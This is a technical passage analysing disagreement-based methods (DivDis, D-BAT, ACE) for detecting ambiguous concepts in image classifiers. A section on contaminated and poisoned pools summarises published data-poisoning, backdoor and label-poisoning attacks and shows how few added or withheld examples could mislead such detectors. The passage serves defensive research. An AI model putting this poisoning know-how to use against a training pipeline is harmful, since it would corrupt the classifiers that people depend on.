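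The second is Office-Home, where the models were trained on product pictures and clip art and tested on real-world photographs. With artworks as the pool, a single D-BAT model scored 51.7%, the same as ordinary training. With real-world photographs as the pool, it scored 51.1%, against 50.4% for ordinary training, a difference within the variation between runs. The change of style seems to have done little harm here, but D-BAT gained little even when the pool matched the test images.

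In a comparable test on the tumor images, DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy, while the best of five other methods that use unlabeled images reached 86.7%. Its pool came from the benchmark's validation hospital, and the test images came from another hospital. Lee and colleagues take this result as a sign that DivDis captures "implicit ambiguity" in large unlabeled datasets, but nobody has identified the concepts that the two heads represent. The heads might differ over some cue that varies between hospitals, such as stain color, or over difficult cases, and we can't tell which from the benchmark score.

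### Two broken correlations in one pool

Unlike a change of style, a second broken correlation adds disagreement that reflects real ambiguity in the labels. Suppose waterbirds in the source data always appear on water and always in the morning, so that bird type, background and time of day all fit the labels. If the three are balanced and unrelated in the pool, any two of them have zero mutual information. Two DivDis heads could therefore learn background and time of day. A user who looked at the images the heads disagree on would learn that the labels are ambiguous, but neither head would classify by bird type.

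Benoit and colleagues built an experiment of this kind for D-BAT. They defined the true concept by dividing the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two sets of five. Airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer got label 1, and dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks got label 0.

Atanov and colleagues had found the two rival labelings in earlier work by searching for divisions of the images that neural networks generalize consistently. The two labelings didn't match categories that a person would name. One suited an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a plain network with no built-in assumptions about images, and the other suited ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network. Benoit and colleagues trained each network on the images where the true labels and both rivals agreed, and used its predictions to replace the matching rival's labels on all the other images. As a result, each rival was very close to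 what its network would learn by default.

The source data contained about 12,000 images on which all three concepts agreed. The researchers used the same source data with each of two pools of about 24,000 images. In the first pool, the MLP's rival was wrong on every image and the ResNet's rival was right on half. In the second, the ResNet's rival was wrong on every image and the MLP's rival was right on half. These are D-BAT's accuracies, in percent, on held-out images with the same make-up as the pool.

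| Pool | MLP | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Inverts the MLP's rival | 89.2 | 56.7 |
| Inverts the ResNet's rival | 55.4 | 77.0 |

D-BAT's first model learns the rival rule that is easiest for its network. Contradicting that rule everywhere gives the true labels if the rule is wrong on the whole pool, as in the D-BAT theorem, but gives a second model that is right on only half the pool if the rule is right on half. The better pool therefore depends on the network, and someone with an unlabeled pool doesn't know which rule the network has learned.

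The truth and the inverted rival differ on every image, so both pools have a mix rate of 1, yet the scores range from 55% to 89%. When a pool breaks several correlations, D-BAT's performance depends on how often the truth differs from the first model's rule in particular.

Replacing the MLP with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, gave a less extreme result. On the pool that inverted the transformer's rival, the transformer scored 76.4% and ResNet18 scored 58.1%. On the other pool, the transformer scored 68.1% and ResNet18 scored 79.0%. So a badly matched pool doesn't always reduce D-BAT to guessing. Perhaps the transformer's first model had not learned its rival as cleanly.

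#### Moving from one pool to the other

For the MLP and ResNet18, Benoit and colleagues built a series of pools between the two extremes. They kept the source data fixed and gradually made one rival agree with the truth more often and the other less often. This is the closest any experiment on these methods comes to testing a pool that mixes two shifts. Accuracy changed linearly, with one network falling from its best score to near chance as the other rose.

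A simple calculation explains the straight line. If the second model contradicts the first on every pool image, its accuracy equals the share of images on which the first is wrong. That share falls steadily from 100% to 50% across the series. The measured scores start lower, at 89.2% and 77.0%, and end slightly above 50%, as expected from imperfect training.

At the midpoint of the line, each rival is wrong on 75% of the images. If the line is exactly straight, the MLP scores about 72% there and ResNet18 about 67%. With the two shifts mixed, each network therefore scores between its worst and best results. The user couldn't tell from either score that the pool contains two broken correlations.

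The experiment is limited evidence about ordinary pools. The researchers needed to know each network's preferences to build it, and they compare the procedure to an attack, carried out here only as a demonstration. Ordinary pools are unlikely to match one network's weaknesses so closely. The experiment also covers only one kind of shift, since both shifts break a correlation between labelings of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and neither adds a new style or class.

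The researchers tested only D-BAT. They expect DivDis to depend on the network in a similar way, but say its loss and joint training of the heads make a targeted experiment hard to design. DivDis may also have a problem with the pool that inverts the MLP's rival. If the four combinations of labels are equally common in that pool, the two rivals are statistically independent, so two DivDis heads that had each learned a different rival, and nothing about the true split, would have zero mutual information.

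### Why more heads don't sort the shifts

Adding a head for each shift might look like a solution. But the number of ways in which heads can disagree grows much faster than the number of heads. $F$ concepts with two possible labels can label an example in $2^F$ ways. Everyone agrees in two of these, all 0 and all 1, which leaves

$$2^F - 2$$

patterns of disagreement. Daniels and colleagues call them disagreement groups and define the ACE loss over them. By default, ACE divides its assumed mix rate equally among the groups. The table shows what that means for an assumed rate of 10% and a batch of 64 pool examples.

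| Concepts | Patterns of disagreement | Share of pool assumed for each | Examples per pattern in a batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5% | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.7% | 1 |
| 4 | 14 | 0.7% | 0 |
| 5 | 30 | 0.3% | 0 |

The last column uses the ACE paper's rule, which rounds down. With four concepts, the default setting would select no examples, leaving none for the disagreement term. Larger batches would fix that. Treating the patterns jointly would still select seven combinations of example and pattern, but at least half of the 14 patterns would have no examples selected in any one batch. Daniels and colleagues used two heads in every experiment, so how ACE performs with more is an open question.

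Real pools won't contain the patterns in equal numbers either. Each of the two CIFAR-10 pools contains only four of the six possible patterns for three concepts. The pool that inverts the MLP's rival has no images on which only the ResNet's rival is wrong. A pool can therefore have thousands of separating examples and still lack the ones needed to expose a particular rival.

The four-picture collage task of Lee and colleagues is the clearest test of extra heads when several correlations are broken. Increasing the number of heads from two to four raised the best accuracy from 98.1% to 99.4% on the handwritten digit, from 66.5% to 75.1% on the photographed house number, from 62.5% to 66.1% on the item of clothing, and from 51.5% to 53.4% on the vehicle.

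Two heads were too few. The head that learned the handwritten digit would have scored about 50% on the other three pictures, because they were unrelated to the digit in the test. The other head was therefore probably responsible for both the 66.5% and the 62.5%, which suggests that it learned a blend of house number and clothing. Using four heads helped, but the heads cleanly separated only one of the four concepts. Lee and colleagues describe the correct number of heads as crucial, but nobody knows that number for a deployment pool.

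The collages are also a favorable case, because only the combination of the four pictures changes. If the pool also contains new styles, the extra heads can use those instead. Suppose a pool has equal numbers of photographs, sketches, paintings and cartoons, and all its backgrounds match. Four heads sort photographs correctly and treat the other styles as follows.

| Head | Sketches | Paintings | Cartoons |
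|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| B | Inverted | Inverted | Correct |
| C | Inverted | Correct | Inverted |
| D | Correct | Inverted | Inverted |

Any two of these heads differ on exactly half the pool, so every pair has zero mutual information if the birds are balanced within each style. All four fit the source labels, so a user would see four diverse and accurate heads, although only one follows a rule that anyone could have intended. The example resembles, on a small scale, the construction by Benoit and colleagues in which many labelings differ from one another and none is more accurate than guessing.

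Their results on Office-Home, where the style does change between training and testing, are consistent with this. Going from two heads to five changed D-BAT's best accuracy from 61.9% to 62.6%, while DivDis fell from 55.9% to 53.1%. These experiments used stronger pretrained networks than the original D-BAT experiments. DivDis may have declined because its loss averages over all pairs of heads. The researchers suspect that this keeps training from separating the heads properly when there are more than about eight. With 64 heads there are 2,016 pairs, so a few identical heads barely affect the average.

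#### Orderly disagreement on the wrong lines

Another experiment by Benoit and colleagues suggests that we can't pick out the artificial heads to discard by looking for arbitrary answers. They trained D-BAT and DivDis on CIFAR-10 images with one network-friendly rival and a mix rate of 0.5. They then gave each head an agreement score, which measures how naturally a fresh network can learn the head's answers. The score is how often two new networks trained on the head's labels agree on images that neither has seen.

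The true split of the classes scored 0.83, and labels assigned at random on the pool scored 0.63. The D-BAT and DivDis heads scored 0.82 and 0.81, almost the same as the true split, but their accuracy on that split was only 60.1% and 57.3%. The heads had found patterns in the images that other networks could readily learn but that had little to do with the intended concept. They would have passed a check that disagreements are consistent, or that a second training run can reproduce them.

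Pretraining improved accuracy a lot but changed the agreement score only a little. On Waterbirds, DivDis had 28.9% accuracy on its worst group when the network started from random weights and 81.3% when it started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The agreement scores were 0.91 and 0.86. A network that has already learned features for everyday objects is evidently more likely to split the pool in ways that people recognize. It may also be less likely to combine bird and drawing style into one rule, though the experiment didn't test that.

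### Measuring the shifts separately

The published accuracy curves don't apply directly to a pool with several shifts, because they come from pools where only the mix rate changed. The 2025 ACE study, for example, did not vary any other shift separately. Benoit and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work, since they described each pool only by its spurious ratio and left its other properties for later research.

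Daniels and colleagues also recognize this problem. They suggest that a detector of unfamiliar inputs might help estimate the mix rate, but warn that it would have to avoid flagging examples from a new domain on which the concepts still agree. The matched sketches are examples of this kind. In their tests on measurement tampering, the whole unlabeled set was also harder than the source data, and they think this may have made the heads more likely to disagree on examples where the concepts agreed.

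Separating the effects would take at least four pools of equal size, with the same source data and settings for each.

| | No separating examples | 10% separating examples |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | Should produce agreement | Measures detection without another shift |
| Half sketches | Measures false alarms caused by style | Measures detection when both shifts are present |

Accuracy benchmarks leave out the pool that has sketches but no separating examples. If the heads disagree as much there as they do with both shifts present, the amount of disagreement does not indicate whether a real rival exists. Repeating the comparison with foggy pictures or parrots instead of sketches would show which changes are dangerous and which are fairly harmless, like the unfamiliar clothing in the D-BAT experiment.

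## Can contaminated or poisoned data mislead the methods?

Sketches and foggy pictures belong in the pool if the classifier will be used on such images. A pool is contaminated when examples that don't belong there get in by accident. For example, a web crawler may save cartoons along with the bird photographs, or someone may copy the source pictures into the wrong folder. In poisoning, someone adds, alters or withholds examples on purpose to change what the classifiers learn.

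A given set of stray pictures has the same effect on the loss whether it was added by accident or on purpose. But a poisoner can choose the pictures that affect the method most, while most accidental contamination is unrelated to the method's weak points. Results for random contamination are therefore weak evidence about the worst that a deliberate change of the same size could do.

A brief literature search, which did not include ACE by name, found no published attack on DivDis or D-BAT. The closest result is the two-architecture experiment by Benoit and colleagues, in which changing only the unlabeled pool lowered one network's D-BAT accuracy from 89.2% to 55.4%. The claims below about the three losses are inferred from their formulas, and the experiments described after them come from related methods.

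### Adding, altering and withholding examples

*Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) calculates how many poisoned training examples an ensemble can tolerate before its prediction might change. It gives separate results for modified, deleted and inserted examples. This distinction also matters for mix rates, because the number of examples needed to do the same damage differs among the three kinds of change.

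Suppose a pool has $n$ examples, of which $S$ are separating, and the mix rate falls to $r'$. This takes

- $S/r' - n$ added aligned examples,
- $(S - r'n)/(1-r')$ withheld separating examples, or
- $S - r'n$ separating examples swapped for aligned ones.

For a pool of 1,000 with 500 separating examples, the numbers are as follows.

| New mix rate | Aligned examples added | Separating examples withheld | Examples swapped |
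|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 250 | 167 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 1,000 | 333 | 250 |
| 0.1 | 4,000 | 444 | 400 |
| 0.01 | 49,000 | 495 | 490 |

Adding examples can never bring the mix rate to zero, because the original 500 separating examples are still in the pool. Withholding all the separating examples can bring it to zero, and this is easier when there are fewer of them. If only ten pictures in the pool separate the concepts, withholding those ten would make the concepts indistinguishable. In the earlier CelebA-CC pool of 1,000 photographs, withholding two would remove every blond man.

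Both kinds of change can easily happen by accident. Under complete spurious correlation, every source picture is aligned, so copying 1,000 source pictures into the pool would halve the mix rate. A cleaning step could accidentally withhold pictures by throwing out those that look wrong. A program whose training pictures show ducks only on water may well flag a duck in the woods, and a filter meant to catch poisoned examples could discard it for the same reason.

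Halving the mix rate from 0.5 to 0.25 affects the methods differently. In DivDis, the mutual information of the true pair rises from 0 to 0.13 nats if the concepts are balanced. In D-BAT, the total weight on separating examples halves and the weight on aligned ones grows by half. ACE with a lower limit of 10% still has a proper loss, and would keep it until about 4,000 aligned examples had been added. A lower limit of 50% leaves almost no room for additions.

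Extra separating examples can also do harm. On the square discussed earlier, adding 100 would raise the mix rate from 0.5 to about 0.55, and the second DivDis-Seq head would tilt and mislabel 4.2% of the square. Adding 1,000 instead would make it mislabel 16.7%. The same additions would bring the pool closer to the one D-BAT needs, so examples that harm DivDis-Seq can help D-BAT.

Missing examples can't be traced, so finding omissions takes a second pool, collected by a different route. The user can train heads on one pool, keep them fixed, and compare how often the heads disagree on each pool. With 1,000 examples in each pool, disagreement rates of 50% and 25% differ by far more than chance would explain. The user should also repeat the comparison with heads trained on the other pool, because if the first pool had no separating examples, both of its heads may sort by background and so agree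 on the second pool too.

This comparison fails if the same person or cleaning step affected both pools. Pools that nobody has tampered with can also differ, for instance if one dates from spring and the other from autumn. A small second pool may also contain no examples of a rare ambiguity.

### How much can one example do?

D-BAT's penalty for two models agreeing on a pool example has no upper limit. It is 2.35 when both are 95% confident, as in the earlier example, and 6.2 when both are 99.9% confident. In principle, a single aligned picture on which both models are certain could outweigh the rest of the loss.

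Its influence on training is smaller than this suggests, because training responds to how quickly the penalty changes, not to its size. Let $z$ be the log-odds that the second model gives to the first model's label, and suppose the first model is certain. The penalty is then $\ln(1+e^z)$, and its slope is

$$\frac{e^z}{1+e^z}.$$

An example's pull on the second model is the probability that model gives to the first model's label, so it can't exceed 1. If the second model keeps agreeing with the first on an example, the pull levels off while the penalty keeps growing. The first model's confidence also limits the penalty, since D-BAT no longer changes that model. If the first model gives its label a probability of 95%, the penalty can't exceed 3.0.

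When the penalty is averaged over a pool of 1,000 examples, each example contributes a gradient of at most $\alpha/1000$ with respect to the second model's log-odds. This is tiny, but it can be most of the penalty's remaining gradient if the second model already contradicts the first on the other 999. Groups of similar examples are a more realistic danger for D-BAT than single ones.

DivDis uses only the averages of the heads' joint predictions, and one example in 1,000 can shift each average by at most 0.1 percentage points. The effect on the mutual information of two heads, which is at most 0.69 nats with two labels, depends on how far training has gone. If the heads are identical and the labels are balanced, a disagreement on one example lowers their mutual information by about 0.007 nats. Once the heads are independent, adding one aligned example changes it by about 0.0000005 nats. A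 few odd examples might therefore influence how the heads first split, but they could do little to a pair that had already separated. In a batch of 64, one example makes up 1.6% of the average, but it has no direct effect on other batches.

An example's influence in ACE depends mostly on whether ACE selects it, because the disagreement loss covers only the examples on which the heads already disagree most. With a lower limit of 10% and a pool of 1,000 treated as a single set, ACE selects 50 examples for each direction of disagreement. If the heads agree on an added picture, ACE doesn't select it, so it has almost no effect. But a picture on which they readily disagree can displace a real separating example. Training then makes the heads disagree about that picture more confidently, which helps keep it in the selection.

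If 110 examples of this kind joined the pool, 55 for each direction, they could fill every place while making up only 10% of the pool. They would have to outrank the real separating examples, which would be hard if the heads had already learned the two concepts. It may be easier early on, because Daniels and colleagues usually raise the number of selected examples gradually from zero, so a few examples can steer the heads.

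An accident could have a similar effect. If a crawler saved one odd picture 60 times, the copies could fill all the places for one direction. Removing duplicates would fix that. Related pictures that aren't exact copies are harder to spot, so it helps to record where each example came from. If most of the selected pictures came from a website that supplied a tenth of the pool, the user could retrain without that website and check whether the disagreement remains.

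A disagreement that disappears when one source's data is removed may still reflect a real ambiguity. For example, one photographer might have taken nearly all the pictures of ducks on land because they work in woodland. Removing their pictures would remove the evidence of the ambiguity, so someone still has to look at the pictures.

Random subsets raise the same difficulty. Bagging, used in the 2020 robustness paper, trains many classifiers on random subsets of the data and combines their votes, so a few poisoned examples reach only some of the classifiers. One could likewise train pairs of heads on random subsets of the pool. If ten of 1,000 examples are poisoned, a subset of 100 has a 35% chance of containing none of them. But ten real separating examples would be missing just as often, so a defense that prevents any small group of examples from affecting the result also hides rare ambiguities.

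### Poisoned pools in semi-supervised learning

The closest experimental evidence on poisoned unlabeled data comes from semi-supervised learning, in which a model learns from a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. The leading methods of 2021 guessed labels for the unlabeled examples and trained on those guesses. In *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, Carlini (2021) studied an attacker who could add unlabeled examples but not change the labels. The attacker wanted the trained model to assign one chosen test image to a specific wrong class.

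Carlini tested poisoning attacks against three methods on three image datasets, omitting one combination, with eight attempts at each setting. The attacks succeeded 67% of the time when the added examples made up 0.1% of the unlabeled data (about 50 images on CIFAR-10), and 91% of the time at 0.5%. The poisoned models kept their normal test accuracy, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the attack.

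Eight attempts is a small sample. A larger test of one method, with 1,600 pairs of pictures, succeeded 51% of the time, but Carlini had halved the unlabeled data and shortened the training to make so many runs possible. These attacks also assumed the attacker knew at least one of the labeled examples. When the attacker knew none and poisoned 1% of the data, every attempt got the picture misclassified, but only about half produced the intended wrong label.

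The more accurate methods were easier to attack. Carlini suggests that they extract more meaning from the unlabeled data, which would give bad data more influence. If so, users of disagreement-based methods have reason to worry, because under complete spurious correlation all the information that distinguishes the two concepts comes from the unlabeled pool.

Extra labels sometimes helped in these experiments. Against one method, the attack succeeded in five of eight attempts with 40 labeled CIFAR-10 images, but in only one of eight with 4,000. Against another, it succeeded in seven of eight attempts with either number of labels. More labels of the same kind are unlikely to help even this much with concept ambiguity, because none of the labeled images would show a duck in the woods.

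Of the three disagreement-based methods, ACE is most like the ones Carlini attacked, because it also trains on its own predictions for unlabeled examples and can therefore reinforce an early mistake. D-BAT's first model never sees the unlabeled pool, so bad data there can corrupt only the second model. DivDis doesn't guess labels for individual examples.

The goal was also much narrower, since it was to change the label of one picture, while hiding or inventing a concept means changing the heads' answers on many pictures. The 0.1% figure shows that a small share of a pool can have a large effect on some methods, but it isn't an estimate of how much poisoned data it would take to mislead DivDis, D-BAT or ACE.

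More recent work studies backdoors, which make a model misbehave only on inputs that carry a chosen mark. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) proposes a defense against them for semi-supervised image classifiers. It assumes, as Carlini did, that the attacker can reach only the unlabeled data, because people usually select and inspect scarce labels with care. The same is probably true of most disagreement-based detectors. A mark on some of the pool pictures could also act like the blue tint described earlier and give the heads something unrelated to birds to disagree about. But this is an analogy, and a defense designed for backdoors may not help against such a mark.

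#### Would a person notice?

Carlini proposes two defenses that find and remove poisoned examples. One monitors how the model's predictions develop during training, and Carlini reports that it separated poisoned from clean examples perfectly. It may not transfer to the disagreement-based methods, because it targets an attack that works through guessed labels.

Carlini points out that having a person review every unlabeled example would defeat the purpose of using cheap data. Checking a random sample is more practical but is likely to miss small attacks. If 0.1% of the pool is poisoned, a sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of including a poisoned example. If 1% is poisoned, the chance is 63%. The reviewer would also have to recognize the poisoned example. In one experiment, Carlini made the poison less conspicuous, and it still worked in nine of ten trials when it made up 1% of the unlabeled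 data.

A random sample is better suited to catching dilution. After 1,000 aligned pictures join the original 1,000, a sample of 100 contains about 50 of the added ones. None looks suspicious, because a waterbird on water is an ordinary picture, but the sample would put the mix rate at roughly 0.25, give or take 0.08, which is clearly below the original 0.5. To notice the drop, the user needs to know what the rate should have been and that the background is the rival concept, and someone searching for an unknown rival knows neither.

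Labeling randomly chosen examples also helps when choosing between heads. DivDis uses the true labels of the examples on which the heads disagree most, and poisoned examples are most likely to be among these. If the top 16 are all parrots, their labels won't help to choose between a bird classifier and a background classifier. Choosing examples at random takes more labels, but a small group of strange pictures can't make up the whole sample.

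### Poisoned labels in domain adaptation

The most dramatic results come from attacks on a method that uses disagreement between two classifiers, but the poisoned data was labeled. In *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021) attacked methods that learn from labeled examples in a source setting and unlabeled examples in a target setting. One of these methods, maximum classifier discrepancy (MCD), trains two classifiers to disagree on the target data while training their shared features to remove the disagreement.

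The researchers added mislabeled images to the source data, numbering 10% of the target data's size. The table gives MCD's percent accuracy on the target data for four digit-recognition tasks.

| Source → target | Clean data | Mislabeled source pictures added | Mislabeled target pictures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) → handwriting (MNIST) | 96.2 | 85.9 | 1.0 |
| MNIST → MNIST-M, a modified version | 94.0 | 93.3 | 0.4 |
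| MNIST → handwriting from another collection (USPS) | 90.0 | 88.0 | 0.7 |
| USPS → MNIST | 88.3 | 83.2 | 2.1 |

The poisoned models scored below the roughly 10% expected from random guessing because the wrong labels followed a consistent pattern, which the models learned and applied to the rest of the target data. The mislabeled source pictures had much less effect, since correctly labeled pictures of the same kind outnumbered them.

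Mehra and colleagues explain that the poison removed the disagreement MCD relies on. Both classifiers had to fit the labels of the added target pictures, so they agreed on them, and the shared features no longer received a signal to bring the two settings together. This part does carry over to DivDis and D-BAT. If pictures of ducks in the woods labeled "landbird" were added to the source data, the bird concept would no longer fit the labels, and training would push both heads to sort by background. The heads might still disagree about something, but probably not about bird versus background.

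The size of the drop is less likely to carry over to DivDis and D-BAT, because they try to preserve disagreement between their classifiers, while MCD tries to remove it. The digit networks also learned their features during the attack. On Office-31, a set of pictures of office items, the researchers started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and the damage was smaller. Another method, DANN, fell from 84.1% to 59.8% on one Office-31 task, compared with 78.1% to 1.5% on the first digit task. The researchers think that pretrained features change slowly, which weakens the poison without eliminating it.

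They also prove a lower limit on a classifier's error on the target data:

$$\text{target error} \;\ge\; \text{label conflict} - \text{source error} - \text{feature gap}$$

The label conflict is how much the correct labels for the same features differ between the two settings, measured on whichever dataset gives the larger value. The feature gap is the distance between the features of the two datasets. Training can bring the source error and the feature gap close to zero, but measuring the label conflict requires target labels. A model can therefore fit the source data perfectly, make the two datasets look alike, and still be wrong about nearly every target example.

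The bound is not very informative for D-BAT or DivDis, which aren't designed to make the source data and the pool look alike, so the feature gap may stay large. A toy example in the same paper is more relevant. In it, two solutions minimize the training loss equally well, but one has a low target error and the other a high one. The researchers argue that a small amount of misinformation can then be enough to determine which one is learned. Ambiguous concepts also fit the source labels equally well, and a few false labels on examples where they disagree would make the wrong one fit better.

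Inspecting the source pictures may not reveal the problem. In another version of the attack, the added pictures looked like ordinary source pictures but carried a faint trace of target ones. At the strongest setting, this lowered MCD's score from 96.2% to 17.0% on the first task in the table.

Checking the labels is more promising, because the labeled set is usually small enough for a second person to relabel much of it. A record of who supplied each label also lets the user retrain without one contributor's labels. If the heads then begin to disagree about ducks in the woods, the removed labels may have masked an ambiguity. But the contributor may also have labeled honestly and provided the only evidence of which concept was meant.

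## Can a method cope with an unknown mix?

DivDis and D-BAT each suit one mix rate, and someone with an unlabeled pool rarely knows its rate. ACE needs only a lower bound, which the user sets as the smallest share of the pool on which the concepts are assumed to differ. Training then pushes the heads to disagree on that share and puts no direct pressure on the rest.

### How ACE chooses where to disagree

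Two concepts can differ on a picture in two ways. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that the two heads give to "waterbird". For each batch of pool examples, ACE does the following.

1. It computes the probability of each pattern of disagreement. The pattern "waterbird, landbird" has probability $p_1(1-p_2)$, and "landbird, waterbird" has $(1-p_1)p_2$.
2. For each pattern, it ranks the examples by that probability and selects the top $k$, where $k$ is the bound for that pattern times the number of examples, rounded down.
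3. It trains the heads toward the pattern on the selected examples, as if the pattern were their true label.

Apart from scaling, the disagreement loss is

$$-\sum_{x \in T_{10}} \ln\big[p_1(x)(1-p_2(x))\big] \;-\; \sum_{x \in T_{01}} \ln\big[(1-p_1(x))\,p_2(x)\big],$$

where $T_{10}$ and $T_{01}$ are the examples selected for the two patterns. ACE adds this to the ordinary loss on the source labels, with a weight that the user sets. During training $k$ starts at zero and rises by the same amount each epoch until it reaches its full value.

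The logarithms in ACE's loss penalize uncertain predictions. If one head is certain and the other gives each label a probability of 0.5, DivDis treats the pair as perfectly independent, but ACE adds a loss of 0.69 for every selected example. The heads can remove that loss only by confidently predicting different labels.

#### A pool of ten pictures

Suppose the pool has ten pictures, four of them separating. Early in training, both heads still sort mainly by background, although the second has begun to learn something about birds.

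| Picture | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | "Waterbird, landbird" | "Landbird, waterbird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Waterbird on water | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2. Waterbird on water | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 3. Waterbird on water | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 4. Landbird on land | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 5. Landbird on land | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 6. Landbird on land | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
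| 7. Waterbird on land | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| 8. Waterbird on land | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 9. Landbird on water | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| 10. Landbird on water | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

With a total bound of 0.2, split equally, each pattern gets one picture. ACE selects picture 9 for "waterbird, landbird" and picture 7 for "landbird, waterbird". On picture 9, the first head already strongly favors waterbird, as the pattern requires, so nearly all the training pressure is on the second head to lower its waterbird probability from 0.65. The picture actually shows a landbird, which both heads currently misclassify, so training moves the second head toward the correct answer even though the picture is unlabeled. The second head will probably also lower its waterbird probability for picture 10, which has similar features.

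A total bound of 0.4 selects pictures 9 and 10 for "waterbird, landbird" and pictures 7 and 8 for "landbird, waterbird", which are exactly the four separating examples. At 0.6, each pattern needs a third picture, so the first adds picture 8 and the second adds picture 10. ACE would then train the heads toward both patterns at once on pictures 8 and 10, where the best they could do is give fifty-fifty odds.

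As with the stray pictures discussed earlier, ACE can select the wrong example and strengthen a mistake. For instance, an odd reflection on the water could make the heads differ on picture 3 at the start. This risk is one reason to begin with few examples.

### Why a lower bound is enough for a proper loss

ACE's loss cannot fall below zero because a probability cannot exceed 1. It reaches zero only when the heads assign probability 1 to the required pattern on every selected example.

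Heads that match the two true concepts perfectly give the pattern "waterbird, landbird" a probability of 1 on every example where the concepts differ in that direction, and 0 on all others. Let $r_{10}$ be the share of such examples in a pool of $n$, and let $\bar r_{10}$ be the assumed bound. If $\bar r_{10} \le r_{10}$, the pool has at least $k$ of these examples. They fill the top $k$ places because all other examples have a probability of 0, so the selected examples add no loss. When the same holds for the other pattern, the true concepts have a total loss of zero, and no pair of heads can do better.

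If a bound requires more examples of a pattern than the pool contains, the remaining places go to examples for which the true heads give that pattern a probability of 0. The true heads then have an infinite loss, because the loss takes the logarithm of that probability. Heads that assign a probability of 0.5 everywhere have a finite loss, so a wrong pair has a lower loss than the true pair and the loss is improper. Daniels and colleagues therefore conclude that, rounding aside, the loss is proper if and only if each bound is at or below the true rate for its pattern. Their proof covers two concepts.

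This requirement is much weaker than that of DivDis or D-BAT. A user who suspects that the rival concepts differ on between 10% and 60% of the pool can set the bound at 0.1, and the loss will be proper over that whole range.

#### Many wrong answers also score zero

A proper loss only guarantees that no pair of heads has a lower loss than the true concepts, and when the bound is low, many pairs can tie with them. With only ten pictures, we can count the ties. If the source labels fix both heads' answers on the six matched pictures, and each head can give either label to each of the four mismatched ones, there are $4^4 = 256$ possible pairs of heads.

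A total bound of 0.2 requires only one picture of each pattern, and 110 of the 256 pairs meet it. A bound of 0.4 requires two of each, and only six pairs meet it. In two of those six, one head sorts by bird and the other by background. In the remaining four, each head gets the bird right on two of the mismatched pictures and wrong on the other two, so neither follows a concept that a person would recognize.

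Simplicity bias should favor the recognizable pairs, as it does for the other methods. But the count shows that the further a cautious bound lies below the true rate, the less the loss helps pick out the true concepts. At a bound of zero, ACE is just ordinary training.

### Results at five mix rates

In the six-dataset comparison described earlier, Daniels and colleagues ran ACE with total bounds of 0.1 and 0.5 alongside DivDis and D-BAT. The theory gives a fair idea of what to expect. The table assumes that the heads learned the true concepts and that the two directions of disagreement cause no separate shortage.

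| True mix rate | Bound 0.1: separating examples selected | Bound 0.5: separating examples selected | Bound 0.5: share of selection that is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.75 | 13% | 67% | 0 |
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 0 |

In the combined results, ACE with a bound of 0.1 led at a mix rate of 0.1 and declined as the rate rose, although its loss was proper throughout. With a bound of 0.5, it led at mix rates of 0.5 and above and did poorly at lower rates. So ACE does best when the bound holds and is fairly close to the true mix rate. No single setting led across the whole range, and a user who knows nothing about the mix still has to choose one.

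ACE's lead at high mix rates is still useful. D-BAT's loss is proper at a mix rate of 1, yet ACE beat D-BAT there while encouraging disagreement on only half the pool. ACE also used a single setting for all mix rates from 0.5 to 1, a range over which DivDis's performance declines.

The higher bound looks better when judged by worst-group accuracy on the intended concept. On Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and Multi-NLI-CC-Binary, ACE with a bound of 0.5 roughly matched or beat every other method at all the mix rates, including those where the bound was too high. The worst group is probably one of the mismatched ones, so extra pressure to disagree may help it even though it harms matched examples. A bound that is too high might therefore suit someone who wants a usable bird classifier, but it is more of a concern for someone who wants to see both concepts clearly, because the combined score, which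 counts both, fell.

The comparison calls for some caution because Daniels and colleagues tuned the loss weights on each dataset's default pool, where the mix rate was typically near 0.5. In early trials, they found that the best settings varied little across mix rates, but separate tuning might still have improved results at the extremes.

#### Raising the number gradually

Daniels and colleagues tested how much the gradual schedule mattered by repeating the comparison with $k$ at its full value from the start. The schedule made a substantial difference to the 0.5 version at low mix rates, but only a modest one to the 0.1 version.

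This makes sense if the order of learning matters. At a true rate of 0.1, a bound of 0.5 eventually forces ACE to select four aligned examples for every separating one. But training on images lasted five epochs, so the bound rose by about 0.1 per epoch, and the first selections could be mostly real separating examples. By the time ACE ran out of those, the heads may already have learned the two concepts and become harder to change. Training on text lasted only two epochs, so the bound had little time to rise gradually.

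#### Separate or combined patterns

Ranking the two patterns separately worked better on the balanced datasets, while combining them worked better on the imbalanced ones. The difference in accuracy was significant, and the properness condition explains much of it, because treating the patterns separately splits the bound equally and each half has to hold by itself.

| Dataset | Rarer kind's share of separating examples | Lowest mix rate at which separate bounds hold, total 0.1 | The same, total 0.5 |
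|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced tasks | 50% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Waterbirds-CC | 20% | 0.25 | never |
| Multi-NLI-CC-Binary | 6% | 0.83 | never |
| CelebA-CC | 2% | never | never |

On CelebA-CC, even a total bound of 0.1 requires blond men to make up 5% of the pool, but they never exceed 2%. A combined bound only requires enough separating examples overall, so dark-haired women alone can satisfy it.

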